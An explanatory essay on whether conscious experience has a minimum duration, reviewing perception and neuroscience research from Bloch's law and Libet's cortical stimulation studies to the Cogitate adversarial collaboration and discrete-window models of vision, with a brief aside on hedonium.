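# The minimum duration of a conscious experience

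## What a minimum duration would be a minimum of

In humans, conscious experiences such as the taste of chocolate or the sight of a flash depend on brain activity, which takes time. Philosophers and perception scientists disagree about how much time it needs. Some think a process has to run for a certain length of time before it produces any experience. Others think an experience can be arbitrarily short, or that clock time is the wrong thing to measure.

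Suppose a person bites into a piece of chocolate and feels a moment of pleasure. Would she have felt anything if the brain activity behind that pleasure had been halted after a tenth of a second, a hundredth, or a millionth? The blog post *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration* (2018) describes a puzzle that arises if we assume an experience needs at least 100 milliseconds (ms). Consider someone who enjoys one full second of pleasure. Had she lost consciousness after the first 50 ms, she would have felt nothing. But she remained conscious, so did she feel pleasure during those 50 ms? If she did, then whether she was feeling pleasure at that point depended on what happened afterwards. If she did not, and the same goes for every other 50 ms slice, then she enjoyed a whole second without enjoying any of the twenty slices in it. The post's preferred solution is to treat pleasure as separate from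 the brain activity that causes it. The pleasure would then begin 100 ms after the activity began and end 100 ms after it ended.

A minimum duration, if there is one, is the shortest time the whole process can take, which leaves open what to say about its parts. It is easy to confuse with several other lengths of time.

### One flash, five durations

Consider a flash of light that lasts 1 ms, in a dark room, bright enough to see.

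The 1 ms is the *stimulus duration*, the length of the event outside the head. People have looked for a minimum stimulus duration since at least 1885, when Adolphe-Moïse Bloch asked whether a light could appear too briefly for anyone to see. *A Refresher of the Original Bloch's Law Paper (Bloch, July 1885)* (Gorea, 2015) translates his short report. Bloch spun a slotted box in front of a candle dimmed by a sheet of translucent paper, and found that the candle vanished when the slot exposed it for 1/1119 of a second. A light twice as intense had to be exposed for half as long to vanish. For brief flashes, then, the eye needs a minimum amount of light, and a short bright flash can deliver as much as a longer dim one.

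The same point came up again in July 2026, in an exchange about experiments that had found effects of face images shown for as little as 0.4 ms. Mamassian and Wexler (2026), in *The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception*, objected that shortening such an image amounts to dimming it. Their three observers compared a face shown for 2.8 ms at full contrast with the same face shown for longer at lower contrast. The two looked equal when the longer one had 45% contrast at 5.6 ms, or 32% at 8.3 ms, close to the 50% and 33% that Bloch's law predicts. The experimenters replied in Lanfranco, Amerio and colleagues (2026), *Reply to “The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration”*. They agreed that exposure time works as a kind of intensity but defended its use. As evidence, they reported that 18 participants located upright faces better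 than inverted ones at 4.9 ms, even though the two did not differ measurably in apparent contrast. Both sides treat exposure time as a way to set the amount of light, and neither claims that it measures how long anything in the brain lasts.

*Latency* is the delay between the flash and the experience of it. During this delay, light triggers cells in the retina, signals travel along the optic nerve, and the visual areas of the brain process them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* collects estimates of 50–80 ms for a basic sensation, about a quarter of a second for recognising what an object is, and half a second on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's much-criticised figure. These estimates don't measure the length of the process that produces the experience, because part of the delay is transit and preparation,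 and the activity that matters may continue well after the experience has started.

*Process duration* is how long the activity that produces the experience lasts. A minimum duration would be a minimum of this quantity. It is also the hardest of the five to measure, since nobody knows exactly which activity produces the sight of a flash. One indirect clue comes from the encyclopedia, which reports that a single 1 ms flash stays visible for 100 to 400 ms, depending on the type of flash and how well the eye has adapted. That is the experience's objective duration, its length by the clock. Builes and Impagnatiello point out in *Experience and Time* that anyone who identifies experiences with physical processes has to give both the same length. On that view, the process behind the sight of the flash also lasts 100 to 400 ms. Dualists, who take experiences to be something over and above the physical,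 can allow the two lengths to differ, as the blog post does.

The *integration window* is the span within which the visual system combines separate inputs into one percept. If a small red disk appears for 10 ms and then a green one appears in the same place for 10 ms, people see a single yellow flash. A second 1 ms flash soon after the first would likewise merge with it. You can use the window's length to work out which inputs will be combined, but not how long the brain takes to combine them or how long the resulting percept lasts.

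The last kind of duration is *represented duration*, how long the event seems to go on. Mamassian and Wexler found that all their images shorter than 30–40 ms appeared to have the same duration. The physicist Ernst Mach had similarly observed that people experience stimuli of 40 ms or less as "time points". The experience of a time point need not itself be a point, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Mach's finding leaves open how long such experiences last by the clock. The word "century" takes about half a second to say, and there is no reason why an experience should match the length of its event any better than a word does.

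A person's belief about how long an experience lasted is also distinct from its duration. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen gives the case of someone who is in pain for six minutes even though she always believes that it went on for no more than five.

### Why a visible flash proves so little

People can see flashes of 1 ms and much shorter. *Recognizing Words and Reading Sentences with Microsecond Flash Displays* reports that people can read words from flashes measured in millionths of a second. This doesn't show that a process lasting only a microsecond can be conscious, because the process a flash causes in the viewer can last longer than the flash.

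That does not follow, because the process goes on after the light has stopped. A hammer may touch a bell for a thousandth of a second, and the bell rings for several seconds. For the word experiments, the paper's favoured hypothesis is that the light-sensitive cells in the eye keep responding after the flash is over. Researchers call the result visible persistence, which *Visible Persistence of Single-Transient Random Dot Patterns* defines as a percept that continues beyond the physical end of the stimulus. It arises partly in the retina and partly in early stages of the cortex, according to *The perceived present*, and it lasts longer when the stimulus is shorter. A brief memory of the image also makes up for short exposures. Mamassian and Wexler cite evidence that, for brief stimuli, the total time the information stays available hardly depends on how long the stimulus lasted.

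To test whether 1 ms of processing is enough, an experimenter would have to stop processing in the retina and brain after 1 ms, and switching off a lamp doesn't do that. Masking, in which a second image closely follows the first and makes it hard to report, comes closer but has its own problems.

The opposite inference also fails. Failing to see a faint 1 ms flash is not evidence for a minimum process duration, because a brighter flash of the same length would have been visible.

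### Whether there is a minimum, and of what kind of experience

Some experiences have a minimum length simply because what is experienced takes time. You can't hear a three-minute song in two seconds at its normal speed. Builes and Impagnatiello set such cases aside by defining a *basic experience* as one that a person does not have in virtue of having any other experiences. The dispute is about basic experiences. Hearing the song is not one, because you hear it in virtue of hearing its chords and notes.

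One candidate is the *specious present*, the short stretch of time that a person seems to experience all at once. The psychologist William James contrasted it with the strict present, which has no duration. When you hear one note give way to another, you seem to hear the change itself, and a present without duration could not contain a change. *Time consciousness* (Kent and Wittmann, 2021) reports estimates of the specious present's length that run from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, but such a figure may be the duration that an experience represents or the duration of the experience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes both options. On the extensional model, the experience itself lasts as long as the interval, so a one-second specious present is a one-second experience. On the retentional model, an experience with little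 or no duration of its own represents the interval, much as a single page of a score can show several bars of music.

Two questions organise the dispute. Is there a minimum at all? And if there is, what unit does it come in?

The claim that experience has a minimum duration is stronger than the claim that experience takes time. Someone could deny that any experience fits into a durationless instant and still allow experiences to get shorter without limit, so that a millionth of a second of pleasure would be possible. A minimum is a length greater than zero below which no basic experience falls. Builes and Impagnatiello, who reject the minimum, think that the usual reasons for the weaker claim, such as that the firing of neurons and other physical processes behind experience need some minimum time, also support the stronger one. They state the minimum as a claim about the experiences that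 humans actually have, so even if it were true, other kinds of mind could have shorter ones.

The main answers are these:

- Brain activity has to persist for some time, perhaps hundreds of milliseconds, before a person feels anything.
- Experience arrives in discrete windows, and nothing shorter than one window counts as an experience.
- The smallest experience is an extended present, long enough to contain a change.
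- There is no minimum, and a person can be conscious at an instant.
- A system's own causal structure sets the length of its moments. This is the answer of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way the parts of a system affect one another.
- The minimum is a number of steps in a computation, and the clock does not matter.

The answer in terms of steps comes from *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, note that theorists usually define an algorithm purely as a sequence of transitions between states. Such a definition does not include how long a transition takes. They write that requiring the transitions to happen at a certain speed would therefore go against the letter of the view, though arguably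 not its spirit.

### Why the unit matters for engineered pleasure

Whether the minimum is measured in clock time or in steps matters little for an ordinary brain, because neurons work at roughly fixed speeds, but it could matter a great deal for a machine. According to a comparison Mogensen cites, electronic circuits can change their internal states billions of times faster than neurons react, so a process that takes a brain a tenth of a second might take a circuit far less than a millionth of a second.

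The clearest case is *hedonium*, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Nobody has built or tried to build any, according to the essay *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, and it is unclear whether the quantity to be maximised makes sense. Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone has defined a unit of pleasure. If nobody has, "pleasure per joule" has no definite meaning.

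Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, listed ways an artificial intelligence might save computing resources if it were trying to produce as much pleasure as possible. It could leave out memory, perception and language, simulate minds coarsely, replace repeated calculations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom's list does not mention shortening the process, but the same reasoning supports it. If a pleasure is complete after a microsecond, the hardware could then start another one. The AI would run the shortest process that still produces pleasure, reset it, and run it again. This gains a great deal if each separate pleasure has value, but may gain nothing if the value lies in the total seconds of pleasure by the clock.

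A minimum duration would limit how short the design's cycles could be. Cycles just below the minimum would use almost as much energy as cycles just above it, but would produce no pleasure if the reset really does end one process and begin another. The limit depends on whether the minimum is measured in time or in steps. Suppose the smallest pleasure takes a brain 100 ms and consists of 100 sequential steps of 1 ms each. If the minimum is 100 ms, a single process can complete at most ten pleasures a second on any hardware. If it is 100 steps, a circuit that takes a nanosecond per step could complete ten million a second.

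## The view that brain activity must persist before anything is felt

The best-known case for a minimum in clock time comes from Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco. He worked with awake neurosurgical patients who had electrodes on or in their brains for medical reasons, so he could stimulate the brain directly and ask them what they felt. Libet (1999), in *How does conscious experience arise?*, set out the "time-on" theory he drew from this work. According to this theory, the right neurons have to stay active for up to about 500 ms before a person feels anything. If they stop sooner, the person may still detect the stimulus and react to it, but without experiencing it.

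Libet inferred from this view that speech, musical performance and fast reactions in sport all begin unconsciously, and that people feel a touch about half a second after it happens. To explain why nobody notices the delay, he proposed that we date the experience back to when the first signal reached the cortex. He also concluded that conscious experiences must be discontinuous, but this doesn't follow. A stream of experience could run half a second late and still be continuous, as a delayed live broadcast is.

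On Libet's account, the half-second is the minimum duration of the brain activity, not of the feeling it produces. The feeling starts once the activity has gone on for long enough, and it might then be very short. Activity that stopped after 400 ms would produce no feeling.

### Half a second of pulses

The figure rests on experiments that Libet's team published in 1964, which *The Timing of Conscious Experience* (Gomes, 1998) reviews in detail. The team applied electrical pulses to the part of patients' cortex that handles touch and asked whether they felt anything. They varied the strength and frequency of the pulses and the length of the trains of pulses. Even a strong single pulse often produced no sensation, whereas a train of much weaker pulses did. The team then looked for the shortest train that patients could feel.

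| Stimulus | Shortest train that patients felt |
|---|---|
| Cortex, weakest effective pulses, more than 15 a second | 500 ms to 1 s |
| Cortex, weakest effective pulses, 8 a second | 5 to 10 s |
| Cortex, strongest pulses | about 100 ms (a tentative estimate by Libet) |
| Skin, weakest effective pulses, 30 a second | 33 to 100 ms |
| Skin, ordinary strength | a single pulse |

Libet's half-second comes from the first row. Nobody infers from the second row that feeling a touch takes ten seconds, and Gomes sees little reason to treat the first row differently. Weak pulses to the surface of the brain are an unusual way to cause a sensation, and signals that arrive from the skin along the normal pathways may be much more effective.

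To explain why a single pulse to the skin can be felt, Libet suggested that it sets off half a second of activity in the cortex, and he pointed to electrical responses that last 500 ms or more after a touch. He also suggested that after a short, strong train of pulses to the cortex, neurons might stay active long enough for the activity to total half a second.

Libet's later work counts against the second suggestion. In Libet and colleagues (1979), *Subjective referral of the timing for a conscious experience*, patients received a train of pulses to the cortex and a pulse to the skin, and judged which sensation came first. Some of the cortical trains were strong enough that they needed to last only 200 to 300 ms to be felt. The skin pulse came 200 to 300 ms after such a train began, about when the train had become long enough to feel. If the cortical sensation still needed a full half-second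 of activity, the patients should have felt the skin pulse first. As Gomes notes, they generally judged the two to be simultaneous. Libet himself wrote in 1982 that the brain activity needed for a sensation is complete at or near the end of the required train, whether 500 ms or 200 ms long, which means that the time needed isn't always half a second.

Libet took the activity during the train of pulses to be what a conscious sensation requires, but Gomes thinks most of it is preparation. Gomes compares it to a nerve that has to receive eleven pulses, 20 ms apart, before a muscle twitches. The twitch comes 50 ms after the eleventh pulse, and every further pulse produces another twitch 50 ms later. The first twitch comes 250 ms after the first pulse, but it would be odd to say that the nerve takes 250 ms to cause a twitch, because it takes only 50 ms once the earlier pulses have made the tissue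 excitable enough.

Pockett (2002), in *On subjective back-referral and how long it takes to become conscious*, reinterpreted Libet's data in this way and concluded that a stimulus takes only 80 ms to reach consciousness. Libet (2006), in *The timing of brain events*, replied that several lines of evidence rule out a gradual build-up towards the firing of neurons.

### Detection without feeling

A study of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays touch signals to the cortex, provides evidence against the simplest build-up account. In *Control of the transition from sensory detection to sensory awareness in man*, Libet, Pearl and colleagues (1991) worked with patients who had electrodes implanted in the thalamus to control severe pain. Each trial had two intervals, one of which contained a train of pulses at 72 per second, lasting from 0 to 750 ms. The patients had to say which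 interval contained the pulses, guessing if necessary, and whether they had felt anything.

Patients picked the right interval more than half the time even when the train was too short for them to feel anything. They needed a significantly longer train to go from guessing correctly to having even a doubtful feeling. Libet's team concluded that extra time alone can make unconscious detection conscious.

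This is the strongest support for the time-on theory, because it compares the same kind of pulses in the same place. It also shows that the short trains affected the brain, since they influenced which interval the patients chose. But a longer train also delivers more stimulation. At 72 pulses a second, a train of 250 ms contains 18 pulses and a train of 500 ms contains 36. Bloch's candle raised the same problem for vision, since a longer flash delivers more light. The 1964 results suggest that the amount matters, since stronger pulses could make up for a shorter train. To show that time matters in its own right, an experimenter would have to hold the total effect on the neurons fixed and vary only how long it lasted.

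Libet's results could also reflect the limits of memory, because patients gave their answers after the train was over. If a short train caused a faint feeling that lasted 100 ms and left no trace, the patient would report feeling nothing but might still guess correctly. A feeling would then need fewer pulses to occur than to be remembered. Asking people what they felt can't distinguish this possibility from Libet's reading, and almost every experiment on the subject has the same problem.

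The half-second figure therefore applies to weak artificial pulses, not to how long it takes to feel something in general. Estimates of the delay for a touch on the skin are shorter. Gomes, who also rejects Libet's figure, puts it at 230 ms or more for a barely detectable touch, almost three times Pockett's 80 ms. Gwynne and Tamè (2026), in *Conscious Tactile Perception Depends on Early Processing in Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, gave volunteers a faint electrical tap on the finger and then disturbed the touch cortex with a single magnetic pulse. The volunteers became worse at detecting the tap when the magnetic pulse came 25 or 75 ms after it, but not when it came at 130 ms. If the touch cortex had to work undisturbed for half a second, the later pulse should also have impaired detection. But the necessary activity may have moved elsewhere in the brain by then.

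Libet's more general idea, that lasting activity distinguishes what we feel from what we merely register, has held up better than the specific duration he proposed. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies that used electrodes inside human brains. In one study, 30 patients received faint electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm. Sustained activity in the parietal operculum, a region beside the touch cortex, distinguished felt pulses from missed ones better than activity anywhere else did. This activity was all-or-none, and it also appeared when the patients did not have to report anything. The evidence is correlational, since nobody cut the activity short to see whether the feeling would disappear too.

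### How long a brief sound lasts in the mind

Libet asked how much brain activity must precede a feeling. Robert Efron tried to measure how long the percept itself lasts, in *The Minimum Duration of a Perception* (1970) and a companion paper from the same year. His listeners heard a burst of noise in one ear and a tone in the other, and adjusted the timing until the tone seemed to start exactly when the noise stopped. If the tone actually started 100 ms after the noise stopped, Efron inferred that the percept of the noise had outlasted the noise by 100 ms.

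All bursts shorter than about 130 ms seemed to end roughly 130 ms after they began, so a 30 ms burst seemed to end about 100 ms late and a 100 ms burst about 30 ms late. For bursts longer than 130 ms, the error no longer depended on length. When listeners matched the beginnings of sounds, the error was about the same at every length, so short sounds seemed to start normally and end late. On this evidence, a percept lasts at least about 130 ms, however short the stimulus. In *The measurement of perceptual durations*, Efron (1972) went on to argue that consciousness, which philosophers often call immeasurable, can be measured in time.

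Other listeners did not behave like Efron's. Penner (1975) repeated the procedure with two people in *The perception of offset*. If Efron was right, each extra millisecond of noise should reduce the lag by one millisecond, giving a slope of −1. One listener had a slope of −0.64 and the other had a nearly flat slope of −0.02. Three more listeners had slopes of −0.71, −0.04 and +0.28. Reaction times also conflicted with Efron's view. C. E. Robinson had asked people to respond when a sound ended, and they took about 185 ms whether it had lasted 5 ms or 200 ms. If every short percept lasted 130 ms, they should have responded about 125 ms more slowly to the 5 ms sound than to the 200 ms sound.

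Penner explained the disagreement by supposing that the ear and brain keep a running average of the sound over the last *T* milliseconds. When a short burst arrives, the average rises, stays level for a while and then falls. The listener treats some point in the fall as the end of the sound. A listener who picks the start of the fall produces Efron's slope of −1. The listener with the flat slope seems to have waited until the fall was 98% complete, and the listener with a slope of −0.64 until it was 36% complete. On this model, Efron's result depends on which point his listeners happened to treat as the end.

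The model still includes persistence, because a burst of *d* milliseconds leaves a trace that lasts *T* + *d* milliseconds, and even the briefest click leaves a trace at least *T* long. But if a trace fades gradually, there may be no exact moment when the sound stops being heard, or there may be one that this method can't find. Either way, the 130 ms isn't a clean measurement of how long an experience lasts.

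*T* is also unlikely to be the same for everything we perceive. In *The time-intensity relation in visual perception as a function of observer's task*, Kahneman and Norman measured the longest time over which Bloch's trade-off between intensity and duration holds. It was about 100 ms when people judged brightness and 200 to 350 ms when they identified digits under the same conditions. Kahneman and Norman concluded that this limit depends on the task and isn't the length of a fixed early phase of seeing.

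Even if every listener had given exactly 130 ms, that figure would have been the length of a response that ended naturally, and something could still cut such a response short.

### Two reasons why activity might have to last

Neuroscientists have proposed two mechanisms that would explain why a brief burst of brain activity couldn't be enough to produce an experience. Such an explanation would make Efron's and Libet's numbers more convincing.

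When you see a picture, signals sweep from the eye through one visual area after another, and the later areas then send signals back to the earlier ones. According to recurrent processing theory, this feedback is the experience, and the first sweep is unconscious. A process that ended with the first sweep would therefore produce no experience, and the minimum would be at least the time a signal needs to reach the later areas and return.

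The second is ignition, which belongs to global neuronal workspace theory. In this theory, the visual areas can process a picture without the person being aware of it. The picture becomes conscious when activity crosses a threshold and amplifies itself, suddenly spreading to areas in the parietal and prefrontal cortex, which make the picture available to the rest of the brain. A signal too weak or too short to cross the threshold would die away and leave no experience, which fits Libet's idea fairly well.

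Recordings from inside the brain give rough timings. In one experiment that Stockart and colleagues review, patients were shown words, some hidden by masking. The early responses at the back of the brain were the same whether or not the word was hidden, and differences appeared at about 200 ms. In another, areas that specialise in faces and other categories responded much more strongly to pictures that the patients recognised, starting at about 150 ms. Overall, the review places the activity that goes with seeing from around 250 ms, in both the later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists expect ignition in the prefrontal cortex between 300 and 500 ms. One outlier is a study of hearing in which a frontal area responded after only 25 ms to sounds that people noticed.

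These figures are latencies, so they don't show how long the activity must last once it has started. Feedback that began at 200 ms might be enough for an experience by 210 ms, or it might have to continue for another 200 ms. Some of the late activity may also be preparation for reporting rather than part of seeing, since most of these experiments required people to report what they saw. One study found that the lateral prefrontal cortex tended to respond at one of two times, early or late, and the researchers suggested that only the early response was associated with the experience.

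Libet thought that duration itself made the difference between conscious and unconscious brain activity. Feedback and ignition, by contrast, take time because signals have to travel between areas and recruit more neurons. If neurons were twice as fast, the same events would take half as long.

Some theorists give duration a larger role. Dresp-Langley (2017), in *A temporal access code to consciousness?*, proposes that signals reverberate in dedicated circuits, and that the pattern of this activity over time triggers, sustains and ends a conscious state. The proposal divides a state of about 300 ms into 6 ms windows. Each window either contains a signal or does not, so the state could carry 50 bits. Dresp-Langley assumes the 300 ms figure, drawing on a varied literature that includes Libet's half-second, whereas a similar model by another researcher assumed 30 ms.

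### What stays active for as long as the picture

Another way to look for the process behind an experience is to prolong the experience and see which brain activity lasts longer too. In the largest test of this kind, the Cogitate project, proponents of workspace theory and of its rival, integrated information theory, designed the experiments with neutral researchers and agreed on their predictions in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The team used brain scanning, magnetic recordings and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

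Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would represent a picture for as long as a person saw it. Workspace theorists predicted a short ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. In between, the brain would store the picture without ongoing activity, and the person would go on seeing it.

At the back of the brain, only 25 of 657 electrodes picked up activity that lasted as long as the picture. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, responded to every kind of picture, while the other 13 responded to particular categories, mostly faces. Even among the 53 electrodes that responded more to faces than to other pictures, only eight stayed active until the face disappeared. Most of the rest responded when it appeared and then stopped.

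In the prefrontal cortex, 123 electrodes responded when the picture appeared. The team could tell faces from objects there for only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the picture stayed up. The second ignition was missing, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of a response at the start and another at the end. A looser search found one, but it responded at 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory predicts. This is awkward for workspace theory, because people surely notice when a face gives way to a blank screen.

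The rival theory also had problems. Its proponents had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the team didn't find this. At first the team could tell from activity in these areas which way a face was pointing, but after half a second they no longer could, although the face was still there and people presumably still saw which way it pointed.

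An earlier study helps to explain how a picture can stay in view while activity at most of the electrodes dies down. Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics during sustained conscious visual perception*, recorded from ten patients who saw pictures for between 300 and 1,500 ms. By 800 to 900 ms, activity had dropped by about 80% from its peak. Yet the pattern of activity across the electrodes in the visual areas hardly changed, and a computer could tell a face from a watch from that pattern for as long as the picture was shown. In frontal and parietal areas, it could do so only from about 150 to 600 ms. So a process can persist in the sense that matters here, still carrying the same content, at a small fraction of its initial strength.

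In one visual area, the representation of the content also outlasted the picture, by about 450 ms when the picture had lasted 300 ms and by about 230 ms when it had lasted longer. This resembles Efron's finding that perception persists longer after shorter stimuli, but this measurement did not require a listener to decide what counts as the end.

Visual areas differ in whether they keep responding while an image stays in view. In *Differential sustained and transient temporal processing across visual streams*, Stigliani, Jeska and Grill-Spector (2019) modelled brain-scan responses to images that lasted from 33 ms to 20 seconds. On the side of the brain, some areas that specialise in categories such as faces responded only when images appeared or disappeared. Areas on the underside responded to these changes and also to the steady image in between.

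The people in these studies always saw the pictures, so activity that follows the picture can't be told apart from activity that follows the experience of it. The studies therefore don't establish that the lasting activity at the back of the brain is the experience, or that the short frontal response is something else, such as noticing that the scene has changed. *Electrophysiological correlates of sustained conscious perception*, a study of electrical signals at the scalp, dealt with part of this problem by showing everyone the same arrangement of lines. Only those who knew about the face hidden in the lines could see it, and they showed an extra signal at the back of the head from about 200 ms. When the lines stayed up for longer, the signal also lasted longer and was still present between 500 and 1,000 ms.

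The larger assumption is that people experience a picture for as long as it is on the screen. The Cogitate team stated this in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, arguing that the pictures were clear, had nothing competing with them and appeared where people were looking. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the plan for a follow-up in monkeys and mice, no longer draws a strong prediction from workspace theory about the moment a picture disappears, because an animal with no reason to care about the picture may have stopped consciously seeing it by then.

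There is some evidence that people do the same. People respond slowly to a second task while they are still busy with a first, and Lepauvre, Engeser and colleagues, in *How Does the Brain Sustain Visual Experiences?*, treated this slowing as a measure of how long someone stays consciously engaged with a picture. The slowing did not depend on how long the picture lasted. If the measure is a good one, conscious processing of a 1.5-second picture may end long before the picture does, and the short prefrontal response could be closer to its true length than the long response at the back of the brain. But the slowing might reflect only the time it takes to deal with a picture, while the person goes on seeing it without effort.

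## The view that experience arrives in discrete windows

Some perception scientists think vision works like a film, which shows one still frame after another. In their view, the brain gathers information unconsciously over a window of time, and then the result becomes conscious all at once. If nothing shorter than one of these windows counts as an experience, the minimum duration of an experience is the length of the window.

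Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) proposed the best-developed version, a two-stage model, in *Time Slices*. Suppose a slanted green line appears for 50 ms. In the first stage, which is unconscious and can last up to 400 ms, separate detectors register the line's colour, slant and duration. In the second stage, all these features become conscious together. Duration is just another feature, so the percept represents the line's 50 ms duration in the same way as it represents its green colour. On this model, the person does not see the line while it is on the screen, and the later experience of it does not itself last 50 ms.

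Two findings are hard to reconcile in simpler film-like theories. People can see motion between two flashes only 3 ms apart, which a brain that took a snapshot every 40 ms would usually miss. But people also tend to judge two disks shown 40 ms apart to be simultaneous, which is hard to explain if the snapshots come much faster. The two-stage model accounts for both findings by combining fast detectors with slow percepts. Herzog and colleagues suggest that a percept occurs whenever the network of neurons settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor state, and that harder problems take longer to settle, so percepts come at irregular intervals.

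### Later events that change what people see

In the colour phi illusion, an experimenter flashes, say, a red disk in one place and then a green disk in another. People see a single disk move across and turn from red to green halfway. Since the brain had no information about the green disk until it appeared, it must have produced the experience of the change after that. Similarly, after quick taps at the wrist and then near the elbow, people feel taps hopping along the arm in between.

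These illusions show that the brain uses later events to interpret earlier ones, but not how long it can keep doing so. Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) measured this in *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, using feature fusion, the effect that makes a red and a green disk merge into one yellow flash. They used verniers, pairs of vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar shifted slightly to the left or right. Two verniers with opposite shifts appeared in the same place within 60 ms, and people saw only one, with the shifts blended.

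The team adjusted the shifts until people reported each direction equally often, and then applied magnetic stimulation to the back of the head at various delays. Depending on the delay, either the first or the second vernier dominated the answers. Stimulation still had an effect 400 ms after the verniers. *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color* reports similar results with flashes of light instead of magnetic stimulation.

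Herzog and colleagues conclude that the fusion isn't complete before 400 ms, so nobody can have been conscious of the fused vernier any earlier. They call this figure "a lower bound for the minimal duration of percepts" in the experiment. But it limits how soon the percept can begin, and they accept that the experiment can't directly measure how long the percept then lasts. Even this latency is uncertain because people gave their answers afterwards, as Libet's patients did, so late stimulation may have altered their memory of a vernier they had already seen.

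### Three shifts in a stream of lines

A delay of 400 ms would also fit continuous experience that lags behind events. To show that vision works in separate windows, an experimenter needs two events that are close together in time but fall on opposite sides of a boundary between windows. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) looked for such a boundary in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, using a display called sequential metacontrast.

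A vertical line appears in the middle of a screen for 20 ms. Pairs of lines follow on either side of it, further and further out, about one pair every 40 ms, and people see two streams of lines spreading from the centre. The later lines mask the first one, so nobody sees it. If the first line has a vernier shift, meaning its top and bottom halves are slightly out of line, the lines in the streams look shifted too, even though they are straight. If one of the later lines has the opposite shift, the two shifts cancel.

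The team set the size of each shift so that people could report its direction about 75% of the time when it appeared alone. When an opposite shift came 290 or 450 ms after the first, ten people's answers split about evenly between the two directions. When it came 570 ms after the first, they reported the later shift. The same people then learned how the display worked and tried to report only the first shift. Nobody could at 290 ms, and about half could at 450 ms, so the length of the window differs from person to person.

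Either a fixed window or a sliding one could explain the cancelling. A fixed window would open when the first line appears and close about 450 ms later. A sliding window would combine any two shifts less than about 450 ms apart. Adding a shift at 490 ms distinguishes between them. In each row of this table, every shift is in the opposite direction to the one before it.

| Times of the shifts | If the window is fixed | If the window slides | What happened |
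|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 330 ms | They cancel | They cancel | They cancelled |
| 0 and 490 ms | They stay separate | They stay separate | People reported the later shift 73% of the time |
| 0, 330 and 490 ms | Only the first two cancel | The shift at 330 ms also cancels the one at 490 ms | People could report the shift at 490 ms but not the one at 0 ms |
| 330 and 490 ms, after a straight first line | They stay separate | They cancel | People could report both |

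The shifts at 330 and 490 ms are only 160 ms apart, and they are closer together on the screen than the shifts at 0 and 330 ms. If closeness determined which shifts combine, these two should have combined, but they didn't. They also didn't combine in the final row, where there was no shift at 0 ms, so it can't be because the first shift had already cancelled the one at 330 ms.

In another experiment, eight people saw three shifts before 450 ms and three after. The shifts within each group combined, but the two groups did not affect each other. A second window seems to open when the first one closes.

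These experiments are small. Nine people took part in the three-shift test, after the team excluded two others. For those two, the shifts at 0 and 330 ms didn't cancel but the shifts at 0 and 490 ms mostly did, which fits neither kind of window. The first window also opened when the display began, and nobody knows what would open one in everyday vision, where there is always something to see. Still, the results are good evidence that the brain combines these shifts in fixed batches. Whether people are conscious of the lines only at the end of each batch is a separate question.

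### Windows of a tenth of a second or less

Other researchers have proposed much shorter windows. Some start from the finding that two disks seem simultaneous when they appear within 40 ms of each other. If everything in one window appears to happen at once, a window should last tens of milliseconds. *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (White, 2018) reviews proposals of 30 ms and 50 ms, as well as a theory that all the brain's timing is made up of 4.57 ms units.

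Others link the windows to brain rhythms. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* gives the typical length of a window as 100 to 200 ms. The alpha rhythm, which scalp electrodes record at 8 to 12 cycles a second, would give a window of about 100 ms. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argues for several *perceptual cycles*, including one for attention at about seven cycles a second and a slightly faster one for perception.

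Some evidence supports this view. Samaha and Postle found that people with a faster alpha rhythm were better at telling two flashes from one. Mogensen cites an experiment in which speeding up or slowing down the alpha rhythm with electric currents changed how long people judged a stimulus to last. Discrete windows might also explain the flash-lag illusion, in which a moving object appears ahead of a flash that is actually level with it. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences* reports that windows of 100 to 150 ms would produce errors of the right size if each window registered only the object's final position.

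White thinks the case for rhythmic windows is weak. The phase of the rhythm when a faint stimulus arrives accounts for only 10 to 20% of the variation in how well people perceive it. Noisy measurements might hide a larger effect, but the results suggest that attention rises and falls a little, not that it switches on and off. White thinks the evidence from the wagon-wheel illusion, in which a real wheel in steady light seems to turn backwards as wheels do in films, is weak too. In one well-known study, people reported the illusion on at most 30% of trials. It takes at least 14 seconds of watching to appear, and when two wheels are in view it can affect only one, whereas a camera-like process that covered all of vision would affect both.

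The proposed lengths differ so much partly because the tasks measure different things. People can separate two clicks that are 1 to 3 ms apart, but they need about 10 ms for two taps on the skin and about 25 ms for two flashes. In a study that White cites, people needed 31 ms to tell which of two tones of different pitch came first, and 107 ms for differently coloured stimuli in the same place.

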